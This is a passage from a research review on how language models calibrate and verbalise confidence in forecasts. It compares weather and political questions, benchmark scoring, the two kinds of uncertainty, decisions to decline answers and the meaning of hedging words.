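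Yang and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by asking directly for the probability of a "yes" outcome. In one variant, they also asked separately for the probability of "no", subtracted it from 100%, and averaged the result with the first answer. This improved calibration for four of the five models tested. Asking both questions also provides a check, since a model that gives 90% to both "yes" and "no" has misunderstood at least one of them.

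Another variant asked for a plain yes or no ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the probability. Every model's Brier score got worse, with GPT-5's, for example, rising from 0.165 to 0.239. A model that would give an event a 60% chance may well answer "yes" all ten times, which makes the recorded forecast 100%.

### Differences between social subjects

Only GPT-4.1's geopolitics scores in Karkar and Chopra's study are arithmetically impossible. The other scores may contain the same mistake, though those of GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet look plausible. GPT-5 scored 0.14 on geopolitics, 0.21 on politics and 0.28 on sports, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.12, 0.22 and 0.28. All three subjects are social, yet each model's scores differ more across them than Claude's weather and politics scores did on Polymarket. The ranking of subjects is uncertain because each has only 25 questions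 and the paper does not report the share that resolved yes. The study also has no physical category for comparison.

With up to ten news snippets per question, all four models became more accurate on finance, but three of the four became less accurate on entertainment. On the question about tariffs on China, the model correctly answered "no" without news, with a confidence of 0.85. After reading headlines that an increase was likely, it answered "yes" with a confidence of 0.65. Political news often includes speculation about what someone may do, and the model treated that speculation as if the decision had nearly been made.

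*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used a larger set of 334 Metaculus questions from the summer of 2024. Lu gave twelve models summaries of recent news and scored the median of five forecasts per question. Every model except GPT-4o-mini did better on the 112 questions about politics than on the 82 about economics. OpenAI's o3, the best model overall, scored 0.120 on politics and 0.135 on economics, where lower is better.

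Lu suggests that economic outcomes may be harder to predict in the short term, or that models are worse with numbers. Economic questions are often about whether a figure such as inflation will fall within a certain range, and several may cover different ranges of the same figure. This should lower the base-rate forecast's score, as it does for temperature buckets, so it does not explain why the models did worse. But Lu gives no base rates by subject either, and the political questions may have had more lopsided outcomes.

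The same data contradict the Polymarket pattern on physical questions. Eleven of the twelve models did worse on environment and energy than on politics; o3 scored 0.189 on environment and energy and 0.120 on politics. The environment and energy category had only 16 questions and is not purely physical, since energy questions can depend on markets and governments. On a second set of 130 questions, all twelve models did worse on environment and energy, but only seven questions were in that category. The agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks because they all answered the same questions from the same news, so a few surprising outcomes would have hurt all of them.

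Human forecasters paid by Metaculus also seemed to do better on politics than on economics, with median scores of 0.017 and 0.031. These aren't comparable with the models' scores, which are averages over all questions, because a median leaves out the effect of large misses. Lu nevertheless compares the humans' overall median of 0.0225 with o3's average of 0.135 and concludes that the humans were far better. The humans' average was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered.

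### How the mix of questions changes the score

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Prophet Arena, shows how much an overall score can depend on the choice of subjects. It covers 1,367 Kalshi events that resolved before 11 October 2025. Each event can contain many yes-or-no markets, such as one for each possible winner of a championship. The models received news and the current market prices. Sports made up 76% of the events, entertainment 8% and politics 7%. The remaining 9% covered everything else, and weather had no category of its own.

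To see whether this mix mattered, Yang and colleagues reduced the share of sports in two smaller samples.

| Forecaster | Original mix | 50% sports | 25% sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.179 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.190 | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.230 | 0.202 | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.188 | 0.164 | 0.149 |

GPT-5's score improved by more than a quarter without any change in the model. The market's score improved too, so most of the gain came from easier questions. The sample with 25% sports contains only 152 events, too few to tell whether GPT-5's lead over the market really grew from 0.009 to 0.021. The pattern could arise because sports are harder to predict, as Yang and colleagues suggest, or because events differ in their number of markets. Giving each of two equal teams a 50% chance of winning a match scores 0.25, while giving each of ten equally likely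 award nominees a 10% chance scores 0.09, even though the award winner is harder to name.

A model can therefore score well on entertainment or politics just because most of the named candidates lose. Comparing its score with that of the market price on the same questions removes much of this distortion, since those easy "no" outcomes raise the market's score too. Comparing weather with politics would require a similar baseline for each subject.

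### The shortage of physical questions

Researchers take most of their questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, which favour topics that people want to argue about or bet on. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses a data set from Metaculus and Polymarket with 6,163 questions about politics and governance and 233 about environment and energy. The 233 questions outnumber those in Li and colleagues' weather sample, but they too mix natural events with energy markets and policy.

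*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, includes many weather contracts but does not measure stated confidence. It gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi and later had them trade on Polymarket. Between January and March 2026, the models lost 16% to 31% of their money on Kalshi. Most of the contracts they held until the outcome were about weather, and they generally won fewer than half of their political trades.

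A low win rate in politics does not mean the models were overconfident. A trader who pays 20 cents for contracts that have a 30% chance of paying a dollar will, on average, lose seven times out of ten and still make a profit. The models also chose their own trades, so the political contracts they bought are not a fair sample of political questions. To learn about the models' confidence, Zhang, Liu and colleagues would have had to ask them for a probability on every contract, including the ones they declined to buy.

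### No tests on eclipses

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to measure whether language models give the right dates for eclipses or other astronomical events with suitable confidence. This includes the total solar eclipse that crossed Spain on 12 August 2026, which was an obvious opportunity for such a test.

The closest work tests other abilities. *AstroMLab 1* (2024) tested a range of models on astronomical knowledge. The best ones were well calibrated and slightly underconfident, with correlations above 0.9 between confidence and correctness. This is encouraging for questions such as what causes an eclipse, but a model can answer that correctly and still get the date of the next one wrong. *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad* (2025) used exam problems in astronomy and astrophysics, which test whether a model can work through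 a calculation but not whether its confidence in the result matches its accuracy.

In *Automated, auditable dating of the Babylonian Astronomical Diaries with language models* (2026), a version of GPT-6 helps to date ancient records of the sky, while an astronomical program, the Swiss Ephemeris, computes which eclipses were visible from Babylon. This is a sensible way to get the dates right, but it does not show how confident the language model would be if it had to produce a date itself.

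Without tests on predictable events such as eclipses, nearly all the evidence about language models' physical predictions comes from weather markets, where the questions are chosen because the temperatures are uncertain. A benchmark built on those questions would not detect a model that hedges on eclipses as much as on temperatures, or one that states a wrong eclipse date with complete certainty.

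Eclipse predictions would be easy to test because NASA's tables list eclipses centuries ahead, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for the outcomes. They could ask a model for the dates of well-known eclipses, which many training documents mention, and of obscure ones several centuries away, which it would have to calculate or look up. If a model without tools got the obscure dates wrong more often, it should also be less confident about them.

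## Experiments on what stated confidence responds to

Weather and political questions on a prediction market differ in wording, in base rates and in how much a model can know about them. Unlike a benchmark, an experiment can show which of these differences a model's confidence responds to, by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

### Events to come and questions of knowledge

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks in five studies. In two studies, participants predicted the winners of upcoming American football games and Oscars, so much of the uncertainty came from the events themselves. In the other three, the answers already existed, and participants were uncertain because they didn't know them. They identified what a quick sketch showed, as in Pictionary, answered trivia questions, or answered questions about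 life at an unnamed American university whose data were not online.

Cash and colleagues recruited 502 people for the football study, about 50 a week, and ran ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard once a week. The Oscars study had 106 people and 15 runs each of ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini, Bard's successor. The sketch study had 164 people and 30 runs of each of two chatbots. The trivia and university studies each had 110 people and 100 runs of each of four chatbots.

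Participants gave a probability that each answer was right, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right. The first figure in each cell of the table is the estimated share of right answers minus the actual share, in percentage points, so a positive figure means overconfidence. The second is the AUROC, a measure of relative accuracy. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If confidence were unrelated to whether answers were right, the AUROC would be 0.5.

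| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard/Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | −2; 0.52 | +1; 0.55 | +9; 0.60 | – | – |
| Oscars | +7; 0.58 | +7; 0.75 | 0; 0.58 | – | – |
| Sketches | +2; 0.79 | +18; 0.76 | +67; 0.74 | – | – |
| Trivia | −8; 0.50 | +15; 0.57 | +30; 0.62 | −5; 0.65 | +2; 0.48 |
| University life | +4; 0.52 | +22; 0.54 | +12; 0.58 | +3; 0.52 | +11; 0.54 |

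Errors in opposite directions offset each other in the averages. People's football estimates were only two points too low on average, but the typical person was off by 16 points, compared with 9 for ChatGPT. On university life, ChatGPT was off by 22 points and people by 14.

ChatGPT was much less overconfident about future events than about things it could have known. Gemini's worst result was also on a task with existing answers. It predicted that it would recognise ten out of 20 sketches and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14, but it recognised fewer than one in 20.

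These studies are weak evidence that chatbots handle uncertainty about future events better than uncertainty from their own ignorance. The football and Oscars studies came first and used older models, so any difference could come from the chatbot's version rather than the kind of uncertainty. The 15 Oscars runs also shared the same nine winners, so one surprise would have counted against every run that missed it. Cash and colleagues noticed that the chatbots always matched or beat people in relative accuracy on future events but had mixed results on the other tasks. They call this pattern highly speculative, also because the studies were run at different times. Football games and the Oscars are both social events, so the studies don't test physical predictions.

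The newest model in the five studies, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was tested in March 2025. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions and found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with a best of 0.65 in the earlier trivia study. Much of that gap probably comes from the questions. Cash and colleagues wrote theirs to be hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. Meyer and colleagues used ordinary trivia, on which the two models made only nine and eight mistakes.

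Stated confidence also depended on the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked again for confidence in it, once with a paraphrased request and once by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. Researchers who compare physical and social predictions therefore need to use the same request for both.

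### What scattered answers mean

Meyer and colleagues also asked each question three more times and used the share of matching answers as a confidence score. This score separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine wrong answers all three times, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight.

Tomov and colleagues explain why repeated answers are informative on trivia but not when several outcomes are possible. If a question has one right answer, there is no uncertainty in the world, and the model's own uncertainty is −log p, where p is the probability it assigns to the right answer.

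Suppose first that the model's answers are split evenly among four options. The right answer then has a probability of at most 25%, so the model can't be reliably right. Its uncertainty, measured as the negative log of that probability, is at least −log 0.25, or about 1.39.

Agreement is usually, though not always, a sign of knowledge. If a model puts 95% of the probability on one answer, its uncertainty is 0.05 when that answer is right and at least 3.0 when it is wrong. A good model can't be confidently wrong very often, because each such error raises its average uncertainty so much. If the average over all questions is 0.3, at most one question in ten can have an uncertainty of 3.0 or more.

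Both arguments assume that there is one right answer. When several outcomes are possible, a model's scattered answers may match the true chances, as an even split between heads and tails does for a fair coin. Tomov and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of answers over K options, the answers alone cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The true chances may match the distribution exactly, in which case the model has no uncertainty of its own, or the option it considers least likely may be certain to occur, in which case its own uncertainty is at least log K.

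Comparing several models has the same problem. If three models are each certain that a different candidate will win, they disagree as much as possible. But if each candidate has a one-in-three chance, the average of their forecasts is exactly right.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known distributions of right answers. They estimated these distributions by counting how often English Wikipedia states each fact. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives 67% and 33%. They then checked how well each method ranked questions by the model's true ignorance, using six versions of three open models. The table gives the range of scores across the models, where 0.5 is chance.

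| Method | One right answer | Several (MAQA, 468 questions) | Several (AmbigQA, 2,553 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of meanings in repeated answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network reading internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The experiment is less convincing evidence about forecasts than the proof. A model that always names Elsa makes no factual mistake, but it counts as ignorant under the measure because it never names Anna. How often Wikipedia mentions a princess is also quite different from the chance that a candidate wins. The proof doesn't depend on the measure or on Wikipedia counts, and it applies directly to elections.

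When a model gives different forecasts in response to the same question, what the variation means depends on the question. A model that gives five different dates for the next total solar eclipse doesn't know the date, but one that names different winners of an election may only be reflecting an open race. Telling the two cases apart requires outside knowledge, such as the fact that astronomers can calculate eclipses.

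### Asking for a range

A single stated probability does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty either, but a model could state a range instead. In *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) asked models for the lowest plausible and highest defensible probability of each answer. They measured ignorance roughly as one minus the sum of the lowest probabilities.

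In an election with two candidates, a well-informed model might give 55–65% to one and 35–45% to the other, for a score of 1 − (0.55 + 0.35) = 0.10. A poorly informed model might give 30–90% and 10–70%, for a score of 0.60. Both models' ranges are centred on 60% and 40%, so a single probability for each candidate would not show the difference.

To find out whether models use ranges this way, Yang, Muandet and colleagues built a puzzle in which they could vary the two kinds of uncertainty separately. A hidden rule moves each letter of a string 13 places along the alphabet, then rotates the string by one position. Each letter of the result may also turn into lower case at random. GPT-5 mini saw some examples and had to transform a new string, and the scoring ignored case. More examples gave the model more knowledge of the rule, but they could not reduce the number of equally correct ways to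 write the answer, which grew as the random lower case increased.

With 80 examples, the researchers raised the chance of lower case from 0 to 50%. The model's single stated number indicated steadily more uncertainty, while its ranges hardly widened. They then held that chance at 25% and added examples. The model made fewer errors and its ranges narrowed, but its single number still indicated high uncertainty. So the single number reflected randomness in the answer, while the width of the ranges reflected how much the model had learned.

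This experiment separates the two kinds of uncertainty in a model's stated confidence more clearly than any other, but the puzzle made that easy because random lower case is visible on the page and has nothing to do with the rule. A model forecasting an election, by contrast, has to work out how much of its uncertainty comes from the closeness of the race.

On real questions, the benefit of ranges over single numbers depended on the model. Yang, Muandet and colleagues drew 200 questions from each of several sets and used AUROC to measure how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, AUROC on a set of exam questions was 0.786 with ranges and 0.733 with a single number, and ranges also did better on two sets of general knowledge questions. For GPT-5, the exam figures were nearly the same, at 0.862 and 0.859.

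None of these questions involved forecasting. An election result could not show whether 55–65% or 30–90% was the better range for a candidate's chance of winning, since both are compatible with a win or a loss. It would be more useful to give the model new polls and see whether its range narrows.

### Confidence in a forecast

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* comes closer to the question because it uses forecasts. It draws on 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, 1,614 of which were used for testing. The models gave a probability for each event and then a separate confidence in that forecast. Sorting the forecasts by this confidence gave a noisy indication of their Brier scores. The variation among repeated forecasts was a better indicator, although it became less informative where uncertainty was high.

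The best guide came from a small language model trained as a calibrator. It takes the question and the first model's forecast, and produces a curve over the possible probabilities of the event. It was trained on the outcomes and on how far human forecasters had disagreed. The centre of the curve is the corrected forecast, which lowered Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. The width of the curve represents uncertainty about the probability.

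The curves are Beta(α, β) distributions. Their mean is α/(α + β), and they get narrower as the parameters grow. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are about 7 and 20 percentage points. The narrow curve would suit an election with many good polls, and the wide one an obscure vote. A single outcome is equally likely under both, so the researchers also needed the human forecasts.

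The finding that the width predicts errors is weaker evidence than it seems. A forecaster who knows that the chance is exactly p still has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. The variance of a Beta curve with mean p is

p(1 − p) / (α + β + 1)

so it too tends to be highest near 50%. The calibrator actually blends five Beta curves, and p(1 − p) is still the upper limit on the variance of the blend. Part of the match between width and error could therefore arise just because both are small for lopsided events.

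The same arithmetic explains some of the models' apparent failure. A model that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads should have complete confidence in that forecast, but its Brier score will be 0.25. To test whether confidence in a forecast reflects knowledge, researchers would have to compare forecasts with similar probabilities, such as a 60% election forecast made with good polls and another made with none. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* also leaves out weather, on the grounds that it is hard to model, so it can't compare physical with social predictions.

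### When models decline to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether a model's stated confidence is related to its decisions to decline questions. If stated confidence were only a habit of phrasing, the two should be unrelated. Four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen) answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions, and separately asked each model how confident it was. They then asked the same questions again, adding a fifth option to decline and a warning to be careful.

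GPT-4o declined to answer 57% of the questions. The probability it had assigned to its answer in the first round predicted well which ones it declined. A rise of ten percentage points in that probability lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points, and at around 77% the model was as likely to decline as to answer. The difficulty of the question added little to the prediction once this probability was known.

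Stated confidence also helped to predict the decision. It correlated only loosely with the token probabilities, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and was worse than they were at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, adding either measure to the other improved the prediction, so stated confidence carries some information about the model's later behaviour that the token probabilities lack. The researchers dropped a fifth model, Llama 70B, because it declined only 4% of the time, so the result may not hold for models that rarely decline.

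A correlation could have another cause, so the researchers changed the confidence directly in Gemma. They recorded its internal activity on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to declining, and subtracted the activity on questions where the preference was weak. Adding this difference to the model's activity on 500 other questions made it decline less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often. The model declined 7.0% of questions at the strongest addition and 66.5% at the strongest subtraction. Accuracy on the questions it answered ranged only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

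Models were less reliable at following a stated rule. When told to decline whenever its confidence was below a given threshold, GPT-4o declined far too often. When it had 80% confidence in an answer, it still declined half the time at a threshold of 46%.

All the questions had one right answer, so all the doubt came from missing knowledge. A sensible model should treat forecasts differently. At 60% confidence, it may be wise to decline a question about the date of an eclipse, since the user can look it up in an almanac, but declining to forecast an election would withhold what may be the best probability anyone can give. Nobody has yet run this experiment on forecasts to see whether models make the distinction.

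### Signals inside the model

The Gemma experiment also shows that the model's confidence can be read from its activity just before it answers. A simple linear formula applied to that activity accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token-based confidence. The researchers had found the source of the model's confidence, but the same activity only modestly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59.

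It is harder to establish whether internal activity also distinguishes an open question from a lack of knowledge. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a larger model as the standard. If a small model is unsure of the next word in a text and a much larger model is confident, the small model probably lacks knowledge. If both are unsure, the next word may be unpredictable. Linear formulas applied to the small model's internal activity accurately predicted where the larger model would be more confident, even on kinds of text the formulas had not been trained on.

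*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a 2026 review, still cites this as evidence that internal activity can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The standard used to tell them apart is weak, because when both models lack the same fact, their shared ignorance looks like chance. For example, if an election took place after both models' training data ended, the larger model's doubt would not show that the race was open.

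Tomov and colleagues' results, in the last row of the table above, suggest the opposite. On questions with several right answers, their readings of internal activity were only slightly better than chance. But these readings were not especially good even on questions with one right answer, and the proof about answer distributions does not cover internal activity, so a better method might still find the distinction.

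Other researchers start from a standard formula for dividing up a model's uncertainty. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give it as

H(y | x) = E[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x)

Here x is the question, y the answer and θ the model's internal parameters. The formula covers many hypothetical versions of the model, all consistent with its training data. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each version, which represents chance. The second is how much the versions disagree, which represents missing knowledge.

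Nobody can train enough versions of a large language model to calculate the disagreement term directly. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that the term has no practical estimator at this scale and approximates it using variance. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) divides the variance of internal activity in a similar way. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) looks for signs of ignorance in models made of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. It builds on evidence from image models that disagreement among experts reflects missing knowledge.

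These methods are meant to catch false statements, where one answer is right. When applied to forecasts, they have the same problem as the example of three models that are each certain a different candidate will win. Models can disagree widely even when their combined forecast is exactly right, so even a perfect estimate of the disagreement term would not show whether a model was ignorant about an election.

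Liang and colleagues study where in a model's computation uncertainty becomes visible. They don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, partly because the boundary between them depends on what information one assumes is available. In one example, a small Qwen model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a math question while its internal activity resembled that of an uncertain model. A similar signal would be valuable for eclipse dates, where repeated answers can agree on the wrong day.

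### Changing only the subject

No experiment described here compares a physical prediction with an equally predictable social one, and none appears to have been published as of early December 2026. Without such a comparison, researchers cannot attribute differences in confidence across subject areas to the subject itself.

If a model is 15 points more confident on weather questions than on political ones, the cause may be the subject, but it may equally be shorter lead times, more lopsided base rates or a larger number of similar questions in its training text. Equal average confidence could also hide an effect of the subject. If political wording lowered the model's confidence by five points, but the political questions happened to be easier by enough to raise it by the same amount, the two averages would match.

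## Hedging words and how readers take them

A reader may take two things from a hedge such as "likely": how probable the event is and why the speaker is unsure.

### "70% sure" and "a 70% chance"

English speakers tend to use "I am 70% sure" and "there is a 70% chance" for different kinds of uncertainty. In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) collected 965 statements of uncertainty about real events from the *New York Times* of 2008 and 2009. They sorted the statements into confidence wording ("sure", "confident", "certain") and likelihood wording ("chance", "likely", "likelihood", "probability"). They expected speakers to use confidence wording when they lacked knowledge and likelihood wording when the outcome depended on chance.

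The newspaper statements fit that expectation. Likelihood wording appeared in 71% of statements about the future but only about 45% of those about the past or present, where somebody could already know the answer. It appeared in 94% of predictions based on calculation or logic, and 51% of those based on intuition or with no stated source.

The subject made a smaller difference, with speakers using confidence wording in 42% of statements about people and 29% of statements about things. The share was 69% when the uncertainty was about someone's thoughts or motives, but 38% when it was about what someone would do, as in an election or a war. Speakers also preferred confidence wording for events they could influence, such as a deal they were negotiating. A language model has no such influence over an election, so there is less reason for it to use confidence wording when predicting one.

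When people choose directly between the two wordings, their choice depends heavily on how probable they think the event is. Ülkümen and colleagues gave 154 students ten events each and asked whether "I am __% sure" or "I think there is a __% chance" sounded more natural. The students then filled in the number. They had chosen "sure" for 62% of the events they rated above 50%, but for only 32% of those they rated lower. They also chose "sure" more often for events they saw as more knowable, but each extra point on a seven-point knowability scale raised the share of "sure" answers by only about three percentage points. A single "sure" is therefore weak evidence about the kind of uncertainty a speaker has in mind.

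Readers notice the difference when they see both wordings together. Another 128 students read pairs of statements such as "I am 70% sure I'll win the poker tournament" and "I think there is a 70% chance I'll win the poker tournament", and guessed which speaker was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. The main analysis covers the 105 students who always assigned the two reasons in a pair to different speakers. On average, they matched 7.8 of ten items as predicted, compared with the five expected from guessing. A chatbot's user normally sees only one wording, so they would probably notice less than these students did.

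The wording also affects how people arrive at the number. Ülkümen and colleagues told 299 students that they had a vague or clearer impression of a friend wearing a cap in yesterday's lecture, and that he wore one either a few times a week or almost every day. Asking how sure they were that he had worn it produced similar numbers, on average, to asking for the chance that he had. But the students relied more on their impression when asked how sure they were, and more on the friend's habits when asked for the chance. If models have learned this pattern from human text, asking them "what is the chance?" should produce answers that rely more on base rates, which forecasts usually need.

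### Knowable events and bolder forecasts

People also give more extreme probabilities when they think an event is knowable. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 75 basketball fans about three upcoming games. Some fans read only that the Chicago Bulls would play the Detroit Pistons on 21 March, and on average gave the Bulls a 72% chance of winning. Others read that the teams would meet on three dates, including 21 March, and on average gave the Bulls a 63% chance for the same game. The reminder that the teams play repeatedly probably made the result seem more a matter of luck.

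An earlier draft of this research, *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty*, directly compares weather with politics. In one study, 205 people answered questions drawn from twelve topics and rated how knowable each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows five of the topics.

| Subject | Knowability rating | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Size of US states | 6.1 | 28 points |
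| Temperature | 3.2 | 20 points |
| Rain | 3.1 | 15 points |
| Politics | 3.0 | 16 points |
| American football | 2.5 | 10 points |

Across all twelve subjects, the correlation between the two columns was 0.90. People rated rain, temperature and politics almost equally knowable, and their forecasts on rain and politics were about equally bold. They did not seem to treat physical predictions differently from social ones. But each subject had only one question. The politics question was whether Barack Obama would beat Mitt Romney in 2012, and the rain question was whether Chicago or Minneapolis would have more rainy days the next May. Asking about a safe seat or the next morning's weather could have changed the order.

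The draft describes boldness with a formula. If a person rates the strength of the evidence for two outcomes as s₁ and s₂, the odds that the person gives the first outcome are

odds = (s₁ / s₂)^k

A larger k turns the same evidence into a more extreme probability. To see whether k changes within a single topic, the researchers asked 199 people to compare the weather in American cities. One group compared averages over the previous year, and the other compared a day picked at random from that year. For temperature, k was about 6.0 for the averages and 2.3 for the random day. Someone who rated one city 25% warmer than another would give it about a 79% chance of having the higher average, but about a 62% chance of being warmer on the random day.

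That difference makes sense, because a city that is warmer on average can easily be the colder one on a particular day. Across all the weather questions, the first group was three points more confident on average than the second and about three points more accurate. Both groups were overconfident by eight or nine points.

A further experiment changed only people's outlook. A hundred students first predicted a series of Xs and Os. Half of them understood that the series followed a hidden pattern, and the other half that it was random. All then forecast which of two cities would be warmer on the next 1 July. Forecasts averaged 20 points from 50% among students who had looked for a pattern and 17 points among the others. This is weak evidence (p = 0.08) that thinking of the world as knowable makes people bolder. Tannenbaum and colleagues warn that bolder judgments tend to have better resolution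 but worse calibration, at least among people who are already overconfident.

### The probabilities models attach to words

An accurate forecast can still mislead if the model means one probability by "likely" and the reader understands another. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of eleven expressions conveys, and compared the answers with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, but generally gave them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people.

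Chatbots and people may differ less in how they use "likely" than a widely reported figure suggests. According to the headline of USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), chatbots use the word for an 80% probability, but people take it as 65%. The article describes work by Mayank Kejriwal's group, which compared older models such as GPT-4 with people. In a preprint, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with people on some expressions but not others.

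Petridis and colleagues add up the average probabilities that models and people assign to opposite words. For "likely" and "unlikely", the sum was about 96% for models and 85% for people, a difference of 11 points. The models rated both words higher than people did, so the gap for "likely" alone must be under 11 points. The choice of models and human studies probably explains much of the disagreement.

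These tests presented the words on their own, but in practice the event they describe affects how people read them. Ulmer and colleagues review experiments in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event was more common. Participants also took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two were equally prevalent. A "possible" hurricane may therefore sound more probable than a "possible" shower, even if a model gives both a 30% chance.

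Models have a related bias when they interpret hedges. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, by Belém, Kelly and colleagues, tested whether models can work out how uncertain another speaker is. According to Petridis and colleagues, models assigned a higher probability to the same hedge when they believed the speaker's statement, and this bias was much larger than in people. If a pundit says a candidate will "probably" win, a model that expects the same result could therefore make the pundit sound more confident in its summary.

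### Hedges and accuracy, subject by subject

Models' hedges do not follow accuracy reliably in every subject. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models 100 exam questions from each of a range of academic subjects, and let them express confidence with a percentage, with words or not at all. To score the words, they used Yule's Y, a measure of association:

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc))

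Here a is the number of hedged wrong answers, b hedged right answers, c emphatically worded wrong answers and d emphatically worded right answers. With 40 answers each in a and d and 10 each in b and c, Y is (40 − 10) / (40 + 10) = 0.6. A negative value means the model hedged more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

The same model's score differed drastically from one subject to another. Across all their experiments, Ulmer and colleagues found everything from perfect use of hedges to use that ran opposite to accuracy. However, a model can get a perfect score even if it is emphatic about many wrong answers. If it hedges only one of 100 answers, which is wrong, and is emphatic about 84 right answers and 15 wrong ones, b is zero and Y is 1. The variation between subjects may therefore be partly due to how rarely some models hedge.

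Another possible cause is that models imitate the style of writing on a subject. Ulmer and colleagues counted hedges and percentages in several kinds of text. News articles used 100% especially often, frequently in quotations from people who were absolutely certain, while 50% was more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Hedges that were more common in these texts also tended to be more common in the models' answers, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. A model could therefore write about elections like a pundit and about rain like a meteorologist, regardless of the actual odds.

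The same hedge can also stand for different levels of confidence on different tasks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by how rarely the model's other answers to the same question contradicted that sentence, then averaged the results for each hedge. For GPT-5, a hedge's average on one set of questions predicted the model's confidence on new questions from that set with a typical error of 0.11. The error rose to 0.26 on other sets.

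Part of that change followed the difficulty of the task. For GPT-5, the correlation between accuracy on a question set and the confidence behind a given hedge was 0.63, so its "probably" tended to mean less confidence on hard questions than on easy ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation was only 0.07. Each model's hedges seemed to keep a similar order of confidence from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for the open model Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27, so a reader would learn much less from which hedge that model chose than from whether it hedged at all.

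None of these studies covers forecasts, so they don't show whether hedges follow accuracy on weather or on politics.

### Training models to hedge

Developers can train a model to hedge more consistently. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues rewarded small open models for stating a confidence that matched how consistently they answered. The training gave good answers extra weight when the model had also correctly judged how close that match was. A second model then turned the confidence numbers into hedges and edited them into the text.

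Training on 2,000 general-knowledge questions raised Qwen3-8B's average match score from 0.54 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. The trained model scored between 0.82 and 0.86 on all ten sets of test questions, including mathematics. GPT-5, without this training, averaged 0.61 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A model can evidently learn to use one standard of confidence across quite different kinds of question.

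Training a model to sound as certain as its answers are consistent is the wrong approach for many forecasts. A model that gives an election favourite a 60% chance may still name the favourite every time it is asked, so this training would reward it for sounding certain about a close race. The method would suit eclipse dates better, provided that the model does not keep repeating a wrong date.

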